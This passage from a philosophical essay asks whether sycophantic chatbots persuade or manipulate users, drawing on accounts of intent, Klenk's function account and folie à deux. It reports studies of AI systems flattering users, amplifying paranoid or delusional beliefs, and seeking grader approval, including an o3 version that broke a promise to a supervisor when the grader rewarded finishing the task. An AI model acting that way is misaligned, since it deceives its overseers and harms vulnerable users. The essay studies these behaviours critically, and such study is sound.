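If the chatbot has no aim to influence, perhaps users persuade themselves. Rose quotes the communication scholar Herb Simons, who held that "All persuasion is self-persuasion", because what ultimately matters is what listeners tell themselves about a message. Addison Kline's *Persuasion* quotes Perloff making a similar point. The user of a sycophantic chatbot seems to be an especially pure case of self-persuasion, since the user supplies the belief, chooses which evidence to mention and accepts the conclusion.

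But if all persuasion is self-persuasion, then a car buyer who gives in to a pushy salesperson is also persuading himself, and the slogan is no evidence that the chatbot did any less than the salesperson. Perloff also includes the communicator's intent in what persuasion involves, so in his view people persuade themselves in response to someone who is trying to persuade them.

Psychologists use "self-persuasion" more narrowly, for cases in which nobody argues for a conclusion and people reason their own way to it. Reply 1 could lead to self-persuasion if it prompted the user to review the reasons for the suspicion, but Reply 3 could not, because the chatbot supplies the reasons.

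Plutarch writes that because people love themselves, everyone is their own greatest flatterer and readily admits an outsider as a witness to confirm their conceits. On this account, the user starts the flattery and the chatbot adds to it. If a user would have stayed 70% confident in a belief alone but becomes 80% confident after hearing the chatbot agree, the chatbot contributed to the increase, whether we say the user or the chatbot did the persuading.

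Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, argue against treating AI sycophancy as a by-product of persuasion. They point out that human sycophants flatter people to gain something and often take the initiative, by steering a conversation towards topics that invite praise or endorsing a view before the other person has finished stating it. A chatbot mostly agrees after the user has expressed a view. If the user objects to something it has said, it often gives up its position, which a persuader would have reason to defend. Du and colleagues trace this behaviour to training data, training objectives and design choices that favour agreement, and hold that AI systems have no intentions or conscious goals.

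Their argument fits Reply 1 well, but not Reply 4, because the user had said nothing against the friend for the chatbot to agree with. It is also an argument about where sycophancy comes from, so even if agreement is not a by-product of persuasion, it could still persuade users as a side effect. Du and colleagues imagine a user who plans to put all their retirement savings into one cryptocurrency. They expect a bare "That's a great idea" to have little persuasive effect, but think a reply that also praised the user's financial expertise would make the user much more confident. They did not test this prediction. Still, they evidently think that a chatbot's agreement can change how sure people are, whether or not the chatbot has an aim.

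### Influence without meaning to

People seem to persuade others by accident, which is an obvious difficulty for this view. The stranger on the train could naturally say, "What I overheard persuaded me to cancel." We also speak of evidence persuading a jury, though evidence has no aims. "I accidentally lied to you" sounds like a mistake about what lying is. If intent were part of the meaning of "persuade", "I accidentally persuaded Casey" should sound just as wrong, but it makes sense.

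O'Keefe can accept this, because he describes only clear cases and, as Worthington notes, leaves open how intentional the effort has to be. Perloff and Rose include the aim in their definitions, so they would have to say that the passenger influenced the stranger without persuading them. That usage is reasonable, but ordinary speech does not require it.

Some research describes chatbots persuading people without being asked to. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth (2026) audited five language models for persuasive strategies in everyday conversations. A model can use such strategies without aiming to influence anyone, since it can reproduce ways of arguing that it learned from human writing. But a model that was not told to persuade may still aim to. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) reports that further training on persuasion about harmless topics can make a model more inclined to persuade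 people on harmful ones without being prompted.

Plutarch's flatterer is a harder case because he wants to please and win favour, and may not care what his victim believes. Yet Plutarch blames flatterers for teaching people to treat vices as virtues. They called the tyrant Dionysius's savage cruelty "hatred of wickedness", and their praise encouraged Nero to perform on stage. A theory of persuasion that had to exclude these flatterers would be strange.

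Ward and colleagues' definition can include many flatterers, because an agent that intends an end also intends the steps it needs to get there. A robot fetching coffee, for example, intends to acquire the beans. If a ruler rewards only praise that he believes, the flatterer intends that belief as a means to favour. Plutarch's cleverer flatterers fit this description. They know that open praise puts intelligent people on guard, so they pass on compliments they claim to have heard from strangers in the marketplace, or ask the victim for advice and then treat the answer as authoritative. They would hardly go to this trouble if it didn't matter whether the victim believed them.

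A cruder flatterer may win favour with any pleasant remark, whether or not the ruler believes it. He would say the same things even if the ruler's opinion of himself could not rise any further, so any change to that opinion is a side effect. Defenders of this view have to deny that he persuades, though they can still blame him for the harm, unless they widen what counts as intent. Ward and colleagues' definition covers direct intent, but there is also a legal concept of indirect intent, which covers nearly certain side effects. Under that concept, someone who bombs a plane for the insurance money intends the passengers' deaths. Counting such effects would make the crude flatterer a persuader, but it would also include any chatbot that could foresee that agreement would almost certainly make the user surer. Requiring an aim would then exclude much less.

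### Which replies would count

On this view, Reply 1 is not persuasion if the chatbot is only following the user's belief, even if hearing the belief repeated makes the user more confident in it.

This view and the broad one differ most over Reply 2. On this view, the chatbot has persuaded the user if it overstates the case to make them surer, but not if it does so because users like emphatic agreement, however much their confidence rises. Two chatbots could write the same words with the same effect and only one would have persuaded the user, so a transcript cannot show whether persuasion took place. To find out, a researcher would have to vary what the user believes and whether the reply can affect their confidence, then compare the chatbot's replies.

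Reply 3 looks more like an attempt to convince, since people often give reasons to someone who needs convincing. But the chatbot may add reasons only because they make its agreement sound thoughtful. If it just as readily gives a trusting user reasons to trust their colleagues, it isn't aiming at a fixed belief. It could still be trying to make each user more confident in their own view, in which case it would be persuading both of them.

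Reply 4 is the best candidate for persuasion, because the user had no belief about the friend for the chatbot to follow. If the chatbot also accuses the friend when the user thinks well of everyone at the office, and tries again when the user rejects the accusation, that would be good evidence of a model-originated goal, meaning a target belief or action that comes from the model and not from the user or an instruction. If the chatbot accuses the friend only when the user is already suspicious, it was more likely extending the user's own story. On this view, it would then not have persuaded the user, even if the user stopped trusting an innocent friend.

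## The view that training or indifference can take the place of an aim

A chatbot may agree with a user without aiming to change how sure they are, but its agreement is not accidental. Training made its agreeable replies more likely because they scored well, whereas the train passenger who put a stranger off a restaurant did not choose her words for their effect on strangers. On a third view, a history like the chatbot's can take the place of an aim, making an influence non-accidental and open to moral criticism even if nobody intended the resulting belief. Philosophers who defend this view write mostly about manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, and less about persuasion.

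### What makes an influence manipulative

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most philosophical accounts of manipulation into three families, which describe it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

Taken literally, "bypassing reason" covers little beyond subliminal messages as people imagine them working, so many philosophers say only that the influence must be hidden. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define online manipulation as the covert use of information technology to influence people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Whether Reply 2 is covert in this sense is hard to say. The worried user can see that the chatbot agrees, but may not know that training favoured agreement and that the chatbot might therefore have agreed on much weaker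 evidence.

In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk rejects the requirement that manipulation be hidden. Klenk imagines a marketing expert who knows exactly why she keeps seeing advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. The advertisements still make her doubt her plan not to have children. Klenk also points out that if manipulation must be hidden, a car salesman's trick stops being manipulation once the buyer sees through it, although the salesman has done nothing differently. If the same requirement applied to chatbots, a company could seemingly stop manipulating users by warning them that its model tends to agree, while training the model exactly as before.

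Trickery accounts fit validation better. They hold that a manipulator leads someone into a faulty belief, an inappropriate emotion or a misplaced focus of attention, as Iago does to Othello. Being 95% sure of something when the evidence supports only 70% confidence is a fault of this kind. But philosophers disagree about whose standard applies. Claudia Mills holds that manipulators know the reasons they offer are bad, so we would have to ask how the chatbot judges its own reply. For Jason Hanna, it matters only whether the reasons or beliefs are in fact faulty.

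Accounts that define manipulation as pressure fit the chatbot worst. They cover nagging, emotional blackmail, and the doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. A user who disagrees with the chatbot faces no such pressure. Because trickery and pressure seem so different, some philosophers define manipulation as either one, and others, such as Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen, deny that any set of conditions captures every case.

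Most of these accounts describe someone who is trying to do something, though they need not require a clear plan. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to want another person to do something and to be reckless about how one gets them to do it. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. Joan seems to be manipulating them into feeling guilty, but she does not consciously intend to.

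Software makes the question of whether manipulation requires intent more pressing. Suppose an algorithm tests many versions of a web page and keeps whichever one sells most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several possible responses. We could drop the requirement of intent, or keep it and deny that the algorithm manipulates anyone. We could say that the algorithm manipulates only in a looser sense, or blame a designer who took too little care. We could also follow Klenk and define manipulation by a lack of concern for how the influence works.

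### Klenk's indifference account

In Klenk's original definition, a person acts manipulatively if they aim to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregard whether that method reveals to the other person any reasons there may be for it. Manipulators use whatever works, which sometimes includes good arguments. In an example Klenk borrows from Moti Gorin, a politician gives voters sound arguments only because she thinks this is the best way to win. On Klenk's account she is manipulating them, since she would have dropped the arguments if she had thought something else would win more votes.

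This definition assumes a manipulator with intentions. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, replaces the aim with a function, meaning an effect that helps explain why something is there. For example, the colours of flowers have the function of attracting bees because this effect is part of why flowers have those colours, and no intention is involved. Klenk's own example is a subscription that is hard to cancel. Its design has the function of keeping customers, even if no individual intended that.

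On this account, a chatbot's reply is manipulative if it has the function of affecting the user and the goal of showing the user good reasons does not help explain why the chatbot gave that reply rather than another.

Reply 2 is the clearest case. If training favoured emphatic agreement because people approved of it, the function of the emphasis is to win approval. It does little to show the user reasons, because two missed meetings and a curt email do not support near certainty. Klenk suggests comparing the influence someone used with the influence they would have chosen if they had aimed to reveal reasons. A reply chosen with that aim would have mentioned other explanations, such as a forgotten invitation or a busy manager.

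Reply 1 is harder to classify. Restating a belief with the same confidence as the user can check that the chatbot has understood it, which helps the user think. But if the chatbot restates the belief only because people like to hear agreement, the reply is manipulative even if the user stays at 70%, because Klenk's definition concerns how the influencer acts, whether or not the influence succeeds. Whether a person has been manipulated is a separate question for Klenk. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, he argues that a person has been manipulated only if an injustice explains what they do.

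Reply 3 gives reasons, but the politician's case shows that giving reasons is not enough to rule out indifference. The chatbot was indifferent if it explained how plotters behave because reasons make agreement more pleasing, but not if it did so because the explanation bears on what happened at the office.

Before Reply 4, the user had said only that they eat lunch with the friend, so the chatbot had no evidence against the friend to reveal. Extending a suspicious user's story does not excuse the accusation. But it might also be a random slip, in which case it has no function and is not manipulation. To tell which it is, we would need to know whether training had rewarded dramatic additions like this one.

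This application has a gap, because the function of Reply 2 may be to make the user approve of the reply, with the stronger belief as a by-product. Klenk's example of YouTube's "watch next" algorithm has the same structure. The system may offer an extremist video because people will watch it, whether or not it changes their politics. Klenk still counts the system as manipulative, but it manipulates people into watching. A chatbot could likewise manipulate a user into liking its reply, and the user's new certainty would be a harmful side effect.

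### When the effect on people explains the behaviour

In *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), Pepp, Sterken and colleagues summarise the argument of their chapter "Manipulative Machines", from the 2022 collection *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*. They first consider whether people who accuse an algorithm of manipulation are speaking loosely and really mean its designers. To test this, they imagine an Instagram engineer who builds a system to suggest videos that will interest people. The system learns to show videos urging insurrection, paired with gun advertisements, because both sympathisers and horrified viewers keep watching. The engineer did not foresee this, so it seems wrong to say that the engineer manipulated anyone.

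If we leave intention out, we still can't count everything that changes people's desires in a way that bypasses rational decision-making as manipulation. Suppose Daniel, who is three months sober, sees a stranger who looks like his former partner, with whom he used to drink, and suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger has not manipulated him. The chapter therefore counts a behaviour as manipulation only if its tendency to influence people in this way is part of the reason it exists. The videos meet this condition, since they appear partly because they hold people's attention. The stranger's face does not meet it, because its effect on Daniel is no part of why the stranger looks that way.

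Under this condition, whether a chatbot manipulates users into stronger beliefs depends on whether strengthening their beliefs helped agreeable replies score higher in training. This is more likely if users scored the replies themselves, as with the thumbs-up button, than if paid raters scored replies to other people's messages.

Suppose that 50 of 100 users would press thumbs-up after a balanced reply. After Reply 2, 60 would press it if the reply did not change their confidence, and 75 if it made them surer. Training would favour Reply 2 either way, but 15 of the 25 extra approvals would come from the added confidence. The effect on belief would then be part of the reason the model learned to write such replies. These numbers are invented, and the real ones cannot be worked out from thumbs-up counts, which do not record how sure each user was before and after the reply.

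### The model, the training process and the company

If validation has a purpose that doesn't come from the user, it could come from the model, the training process or the company. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) helps to separate these by describing possible definitions of manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Incentives come from training. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its reward. Researchers can look for one by drawing a causal diagram and checking whether a path runs from the system's actions, through a person's beliefs or behaviour, to the reward. Intent belongs to the system itself, and requires that we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. A system can have an incentive and never act on it, for example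 because its training was too short.

**The training process** is the best supported of the three. It has no desires, so calling it the holder of an aim is shorthand for saying that it selects replies by a standard. Carroll and colleagues argue that training on human approval is likely to give a model an incentive to win approval by any means available. Their possible example, which resembles Reply 2, is that chatbots often sound authoritative when they are wrong, perhaps because that tone led raters to approve of wrong answers.

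The period over which training measures success also matters. If training scores each reply separately, it rewards the model for pleasing the user now. If the score depends on whether the user still returns after three months, the model could gain by encouraging beliefs that bring them back, such as the belief that nobody else understands what is happening at the office. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about recommender systems, which cannot make someone addicted in a single step but might over many.

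**The model** would hold an aim of its own if it had learned to pursue approval itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for something close to this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, where the grader is whatever process scores its outputs. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that aims to help and one that aims for a high score act identically whenever the grader rewards help.

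The researchers, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, got round this by changing what models believed. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that described a grader rewarding one thing while users or OpenAI's leaders preferred the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped. Simply telling a model what the grader likes would not have been enough, since it might infer that users like the same thing. If R is how often a copy shows some behaviour f, the measure is

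R(grader rewards f, others prefer the opposite) − R(grader rewards the opposite, others prefer f).

A large positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one coding task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the job. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. When those preferences were swapped, it broke the promise 9% of the time. An early version's rates were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 percentage points compared with 78 for the later version.

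The team also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence grew during the run, while results for conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. In other models, training that rewarded cheating on tests increased the grader's influence. On one style choice, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

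These results make it more plausible that a chatbot could pursue approval for its own sake. But they come from coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the settings they tested. They suggest that a model might reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training but, in ordinary chat, use rules of thumb about what satisfies people. Even a chatbot that did pursue approval might, like a crude flatterer, seek only favour without aiming to influence what the user believes.

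**The company** might choose its training methods to keep people using its product. Klenk cites Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, who said that its creators knew they were exploiting "a vulnerability in human psychology" to take up people's time and attention. But Parker was talking about a social network, and about attention rather than any particular belief. OpenAI, by contrast, described the GPT-4o update as a mistake. Klenk thinks the link between what a company intends and how its product affects a given person is usually tenuous.

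However, a company can shape a chatbot without a plan. Carroll and colleagues note that developers who repeatedly retrain and adjust a recommender may push it towards whatever raises long-run profits, even if each round of training uses only short-term measures. Decisions about what to release can have the same effect. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update partly because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

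A company can also be responsible without having the aim. Pepp, Sterken and colleagues conclude that companies should take appropriate precautions before releasing systems that might manipulate people. By that standard, it counts against OpenAI that its release checks included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI could reply that it had not foreseen the problem, but that excuse is much weaker for a developer that omits such a test now.

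The remedy for validation depends on which of the three causes it. If the training process is the cause, developers can change the signals they reward. If the model seeks approval, this may not be enough. Højmark and colleagues warn that further training might only teach such a model what graders reward in particular settings, without changing its underlying preference.

### Whether the account covers too much

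An account of manipulation that does not require intention risks counting too many things as manipulative. A thermostat is easy to exclude because its function is to control a room's temperature, even if it leads people to take off their jumpers. A seat-belt chime that sounds until the driver buckles up is harder to exclude, because its function is to affect the driver and it works by being annoying. Klenk's account seems to count the chime as manipulative. This has some plausibility, since philosophers often list nagging among manipulative tactics, and Klenk does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition. He suspects that it is often permissible, as when parents influence young children who cannot yet grasp the reasons for what they are told to do.

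Few people would object to Klenk's verdict on the baby products, but advertisements are more of a problem for the account. Suppose a shop advertises its true prices only because this brings in customers, and would switch to pictures of happy families if they worked better. The shop is then in the same position as Gorin's politician, so its price list counts as manipulative. Yet most of us would say the shop had informed its customers, whatever its motives. Klenk can answer that the advertisement is harmless, but then knowing that something is manipulative does little to help us decide whether to object to it.

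The account deals well with honest mistakes. A doctor who misreads a scan and reassures the patient has given them a false belief, but she chose her words to convey what she thought the scan showed. A chatbot that gives a wrong date because of an error in its training data is in a similar position.

Carroll and colleagues worry about another kind of accident. A system that is still learning may try something at random that happens to be covert, harmful and well rewarded. A definition based only on those three features would call this manipulation, although the system did it by chance. Requiring the effect on people to explain the behaviour solves this problem. The effect cannot explain the first attempt, but it can explain later ones if it is the reason training made the behaviour common.

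Klenk worries that the account could make all generative AI manipulative. If approval shaped every reply, even a chatbot that correctly says the Earth is round might be manipulating its users. The best answer is that developers also reward correctness, so a reply can depend on the evidence as well as on the user's approval. We could find out how much it depends on the evidence by keeping the user's belief the same and changing the evidence. Suppose the user adds that the organiser of the two meetings has apologised for leaving several people off the list, but says they are still 70% sure of the plot. A chatbot whose replies depend on reasons should sound more doubtful. If it agrees as emphatically as before, the evidence has little effect on what it says. Bhalla and Gligorić's measurement instead keeps the evidence the same and changes the user's opinion. The result of either test would be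 a matter of degree, and Klenk does not say how much sensitivity to reasons is enough.

### Manipulation without persuasion

Someone can accept both Klenk's account of manipulation and the view that persuasion requires an aim, and so say that Reply 2 may manipulate the user without persuading them. On this view, there was no persuasion because nothing had the aim of making the user surer, but there may have been manipulation because the chatbot was emphatic to suit what pleases people, whatever the evidence. Some schemes, such as Google DeepMind's, rule out manipulation without persuasion because they treat manipulation as a kind of persuasion.

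According to Carroll and colleagues, someone who knows that a system is influencing them and meaningfully assents is being persuaded, while manipulation probably requires that the person be unaware in some respect. Carroll and colleagues do not settle what the person has to be unaware of. A user who knows that chatbots flatter people, and enjoys the flattery, might count as persuaded on this test, though on Klenk's account the chatbot would still be acting manipulatively.

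A definition that requires steering towards a hidden conclusion could miss validation altogether. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. In Replies 1 and 2 the user chose the conclusion, so the only objective that could be hidden is approval or continued use. An evaluator who checked whether the chatbot pushed users towards a conclusion of its own would find no manipulation in either reply.

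Good intentions would not rule out manipulation either. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, points out that a system can pursue someone's wellbeing by manipulative means. For example, a company might train a chatbot to agree with frightened people because agreement calms them. Whether this would be wrong depends on what makes manipulation wrong, when it is wrong. Harm is part of the answer, and a user who makes a false accusation against colleagues has come to harm. But few philosophers think harm is the whole answer, because people object to manipulation even when it benefits them. Mills's explanation is that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers" to pull if they work, rather than as grounds for belief. This objection would apply to Reply 2 even if the colleagues were plotting, because the chatbot would have told the user they were right to worry just as firmly if there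 had been no plot.

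## The view that user and chatbot amplify a belief together

The first three views concern what a single chatbot reply does to the user. On a fourth view, the thing to study is the whole exchange, because each message responds to the one before it. Asking who persuaded whom may then be the wrong question, since the user and the chatbot keep changing what the other says next. People who take this view often compare such exchanges to folie à deux ("madness for two"), a delusion that two people share.

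### Folie à deux

The French psychiatrists Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret introduced the term *folie à deux* in 1877, though the English physician William Harvey had noted a case in 1651. Bhutani and Huremovic (2021) list their three criteria in *Folie a Deux*: a more active and intelligent person imposes delusions on a more passive one, the two live closely together without outside influence, and the delusion is believable enough to draw on ordinary hopes and fears. Lasègue and Falret did not think the passive partner was truly psychotic, only "absurdly credulous" (*Crime and Folie À Deux*, 2018).

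Psychiatrists later distinguished four forms, which differ in how the second person comes to hold the delusion. The dates in the table come from *Insights into the Medical Evaluation of Ekbom Syndrome*.

| Form | First description | How the second person comes to hold the delusion |
|---|---|---|
| Imposed | Lasègue and Falret, 1877 | Accepts it without resistance, and gives it up after the two part |
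| Communicated | Baillarger, 1860 | Resists for a long time, then accepts it and keeps it even after the two part |
| Simultaneous | Régis, 1880 | Develops it at the same time as the first person, usually after some trigger |
| Induced | Lehmann, 1885 | Already has delusions, and takes on new ones from the first person |

Current diagnostic manuals do not use these four forms. The American manual, DSM-5, still includes the one-way pattern, in which a "dominant partner" supplies the content of the other person's delusion.

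In *Folie à deux*, Kumar, Subramanyam and colleagues (2005) describe a typical case from Kozhikode in southern India. A mother believed that her neighbours were poisoning her drinking water and using witchcraft to kill her and her son. She kept him indoors and made him break off contact with the neighbours. About four years into her illness, he began to share her beliefs. Kumar and colleagues stress that this is unusual, since most people who live with a deluded relative never take on the delusion.

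When two people share a delusion, it can be unclear who influenced whom. Bhutani and Huremovic met a 47-year-old hospital patient and her mother, who both feared for their safety because of an unspecified crime. The mother insisted that someone had bugged the room. The psychiatrists could not tell which woman had induced the delusion in the other, because each took the lead at different points in the interview.

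The second person may also be more predisposed to mental illness than Lasègue and Falret supposed. *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux* (Arnone, Patel and Tan, 2006) reviewed 42 cases from 1993 to 2005. Twelve of the people who had supposedly caught the delusion had another psychiatric diagnosis, such as schizophrenia or depression, and doctors treated only eight by separation alone. Arnone and colleagues suggest that living with a deluded person may sometimes set off an illness that would have developed anyway. A chatbot's defenders could say the same about a user who becomes deluded.

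### Bidirectional belief amplification

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) apply the comparison to chatbots and call their account bidirectional belief amplification. The team includes psychiatrists and AI researchers, and two members report seeing chatbots play a part in emerging psychosis and mania among their own patients in Britain.

The loop starts when a user expresses a belief, such as a suspicion about colleagues. The chatbot tends to agree and adapts to the conversation, so a suspicious user draws more suspicious replies. People give extra weight to information that fits what they already think, and they take a speaker's confidence as a sign that the speaker has good grounds. This is sensible with other people, but a chatbot may sound confident mainly because the user did. The user then writes back with a firmer belief, which shapes the next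 reply. If the chatbot stores memories of past conversations, the firmer belief can carry over into new ones.

Dohnány and colleagues expect the risk to be greatest for people with certain mental health conditions. People with psychosis, for instance, tend to form confident beliefs on very little evidence. But they think weaker versions of the loop could affect anyone. They also say that much of this is speculative and that nobody knows how common the loop is.

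### A toy loop

A calculation with made-up numbers illustrates how the loop could work. Suppose the worried user starts out 70% confident. The chatbot always expresses 10 points more confidence than the user, up to 100%, and after each reply the user moves halfway towards the chatbot's level. The chatbot first expresses 80% confidence, so the user moves to 75%. It then expresses 85%, and the user moves to 80%. After five replies the user is at 95%. If the chatbot only matched the user's confidence, the user would stay at 70%.

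Until the chatbot reaches 100%, the user's gain on each turn is

gain = w × a,

where a is the number of points the chatbot adds and w is the share of the gap that the user closes. Here the gain is ½ × 10 = 5 points. This is the best argument for studying the exchange as a whole. If either number is zero, nothing happens, so we cannot say that the chatbot caused three of the five points and the user two. It would be like asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

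About 15 of the 25 points depend on the chatbot raising its confidence as the user's rises. If the chatbot had stayed at 80%, the user would have reached only 79.7% after five turns and could never have passed 80%. An experiment that measured the effect of one reply would find a gain of five points but would not measure the effect of this feedback.

Other people can stop the loop. Suppose the user also talks to a friend between turns, and each talk undoes a quarter of whatever the user has gained so far. Confidence then levels off at 90%, or at 80% if each talk undoes half. This may partly explain why social isolation is so common in folie à deux. It was present in 27 of Arnone and colleagues' 42 cases.

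Beasley (2026), in *Folie à deux as a cusp catastrophe in coupled active inference*, gives isolation a similar role in a more ambitious model of two people. Each person weighs their senses, their existing beliefs and their partner. When outside information dries up, the partner becomes the most reliable source left, and the two beliefs converge. Beasley compares the result to temperature, which a gas has but no single molecule does. Near the tipping point, the model reduces to

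dx/dt = rx − x³ + h,

where x is the rescaled difference between the two people's beliefs, r rises with their influence on each other and falls with outside information, and h measures how one-sided the influence is. When h² is less than 4r³/27, the pair has two stable states. Which one they settle into depends on where they started, so a shared delusion can outlast whatever set it off.

The equation supports this account less well than it seems to. Beasley defines x so that it is zero when the two people agree, yet the simulations count a shared delusion only when x ends up well away from zero. The clinical prediction is easier to assess. After two people part, the affected person should recover quickly if only their attention had shifted towards their partner, but slowly if their beliefs had changed more deeply. Researchers could look for the same difference among people who stop using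 a chatbot.

### A simulation with a model in both roles

Dohnány and colleagues tested their account by having OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini play both the user and the chatbot in simulated conversations of ten turns. In each, the user began by saying that their team had left them out of lunch the day before and asking whether this was deliberate. The researchers told the simulated users to show different degrees of paranoia, and gave the chatbot one of six personas, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. They ran each pairing of user and chatbot ten times, for a total of 300 conversations. Another copy of GPT-4o-mini then rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10.

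The analysis tested whether the paranoia in one side's message predicted the paranoia in the other side's next message, controlling for the pairing, the point in the conversation and how paranoid each side had already been. Each side influenced the other, with a coefficient of 0.450 from user to chatbot and 0.374 from chatbot to user (p < 0.001 for both). If the coefficients are in rating points, a chatbot message that was one point more paranoid led to a user message about 0.37 points more paranoid.

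But two parties can influence each other without amplifying a belief. If one person is 70% sure of something, another is 50% sure, and each moves halfway towards the other, both end up 60% sure, which is less sure than the first person was to begin with. Evidence of amplification has to come from the change in paranoia between the start and the end of a conversation. Dohnány and colleagues calculated this change separately for each pairing, and paranoia grew in the one they present as an example.

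The simulation provides little evidence about people, as the researchers acknowledge. GPT-4o-mini probably goes along with the other speaker when it plays a user, just as it does when it plays a chatbot, so both coefficients could reflect the same tendency. The researchers also instructed the chatbot to take on its persona, which in some conversations meant reinforcing paranoia. They chose the personas to imitate what a chatbot might become after a long conversation, but the simulation does not show that a chatbot would become like that without being told to. At most, it shows that a chatbot's replies can grow more paranoid as a user's messages do.

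### Why the chatbot keeps agreeing

The loop continues only if the chatbot keeps agreeing. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so one agreeable answer might make another more likely.

A long chat history can make a chatbot more agreeable even when the history has nothing to do with the user's belief. In the two-week study by Jain and colleagues, histories averaging 90 messages made the models' personal advice more agreeable whatever the students had talked about, even though the dilemmas came from strangers on an internet forum. After two weeks of helping the worried user with spreadsheets, a chatbot might therefore be quicker to agree with them about the office. It might also infer views the user has never stated, since 58% of the students thought the models had described their politics at least somewhat accurately.

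A correction may not last, either. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) tried to stop a Claude Haiku model, DeepSeek V4-Flash and a Qwen model from affirming the delusions of simulated users. Luthra told a model to be honest, told it that its replies had made the user more confident, or asked it to assess its own conduct partway through. Each method made the models clearly disagree with the user, but they drifted back to affirming the delusion within a few turns once the user returned to the original theme.

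The models correctly criticised the same claims when Luthra presented them outside the conversation, so missing knowledge does not explain why they agreed. Luthra's best explanation is that a brief correction cannot outweigh all the agreement already in the conversation, but this is untested. A study could test it by making the model's earlier replies neutral, leaving the user's messages unchanged, and checking whether the correction then lasts. Luthra used small samples and tried most of the methods on only one model, so the results are preliminary and need testing in larger studies.

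A model that starts out disagreeing can also give way over a long conversation. In *Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure*, Huang (2026) had a model play a stubborn, mistaken user who argued for up to 25 turns. All seven models tested gave way more often as the conversation went on. Emotional appeals were the tactic most closely associated with giving way, whereas Luthra saw no clear effect from removing emotional content. But Huang's simulated user was arguing with a model that disagreed, while Luthra's was mostly talking to one that already agreed.

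Some chatbots do not drift towards the user. Slashdot reported on tests of five models, all since superseded, in which the safer ones became more cautious as conversations with a deluded user went on. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did best, and Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro did worst. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that when users kept repeating a false statement, seven models affirmed it in between 0.08% and 12.3% of their responses. Those statements included the claim that a square has five sides, which is much easier to reject than a suspicion about an office the chatbot has never seen.

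A cautious chatbot reverses the toy loop. If it always speaks 10 points less confidently than the user, and the user still moves halfway toward it each turn, the user's confidence falls from 70% to 45% in five turns. The user now thinks the belief is more likely false than true, after a series of steps too small to notice individually. So the exchange can increase doubt as easily as certainty, and the direction depends heavily on how the developer trained the model.

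### Whether the delusion is shared

The comparison with folie à deux works only if both parties hold the same belief, and a chatbot may not have beliefs. Dohnány and colleagues accept this and use "belief" as shorthand for the chatbot's ability to play the part of someone who believes something.

Even on that reading, a chatbot can be unlike a deluded partner. Some models write out their reasoning before they reply, and Huang found that this reasoning often contained the correct position even when the reply adopted the user's mistaken one. The son in Kozhikode, by contrast, did not privately think the water was safe. A chatbot that reasons one way and replies another is more like a relative who humours a deluded person to keep the peace. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to how a model reached its answer, but this evidence gives little support to the idea that the chatbot has come to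 share the delusion.

Our user suspected a plot before the conversation began, whereas people who worry about chatbots and delusions often describe the chatbot as leading the user astray. In DSM-5's terms, the user is the dominant partner who supplies the content, and the chatbot adopts it. The chatbot also resembles the second person in the imposed form of folie à deux, since it accepts the belief without resistance and, in Luthra's tests, rejected the same claims when they were separated from the conversation.

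This reversal weakens the analogy, because the textbook pattern explains how the second person comes to hold the delusion, and the concern with chatbots is what happens to the first. A better precedent is the partners' support for each other. Kumar and colleagues use criteria from 1956 that require clear evidence that the partners support each other and accept each other's delusions. The mother in Kozhikode may well have become surer of the poisoning once her son believed in it too, although the case report does not say so. If she did, her position was much like that of the worried user after Reply 2, because both had a suspicion of their own and then heard it from someone else.

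*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) notes that the delusion is often about the AI as well as developed through it, as when someone becomes convinced that it is conscious or in love with them. The chatbot is then agreeing with a claim about itself, and the user might think it a better source on that claim than neighbours or colleagues, who were not part of the conversation.

### Two other accounts of what happens between them

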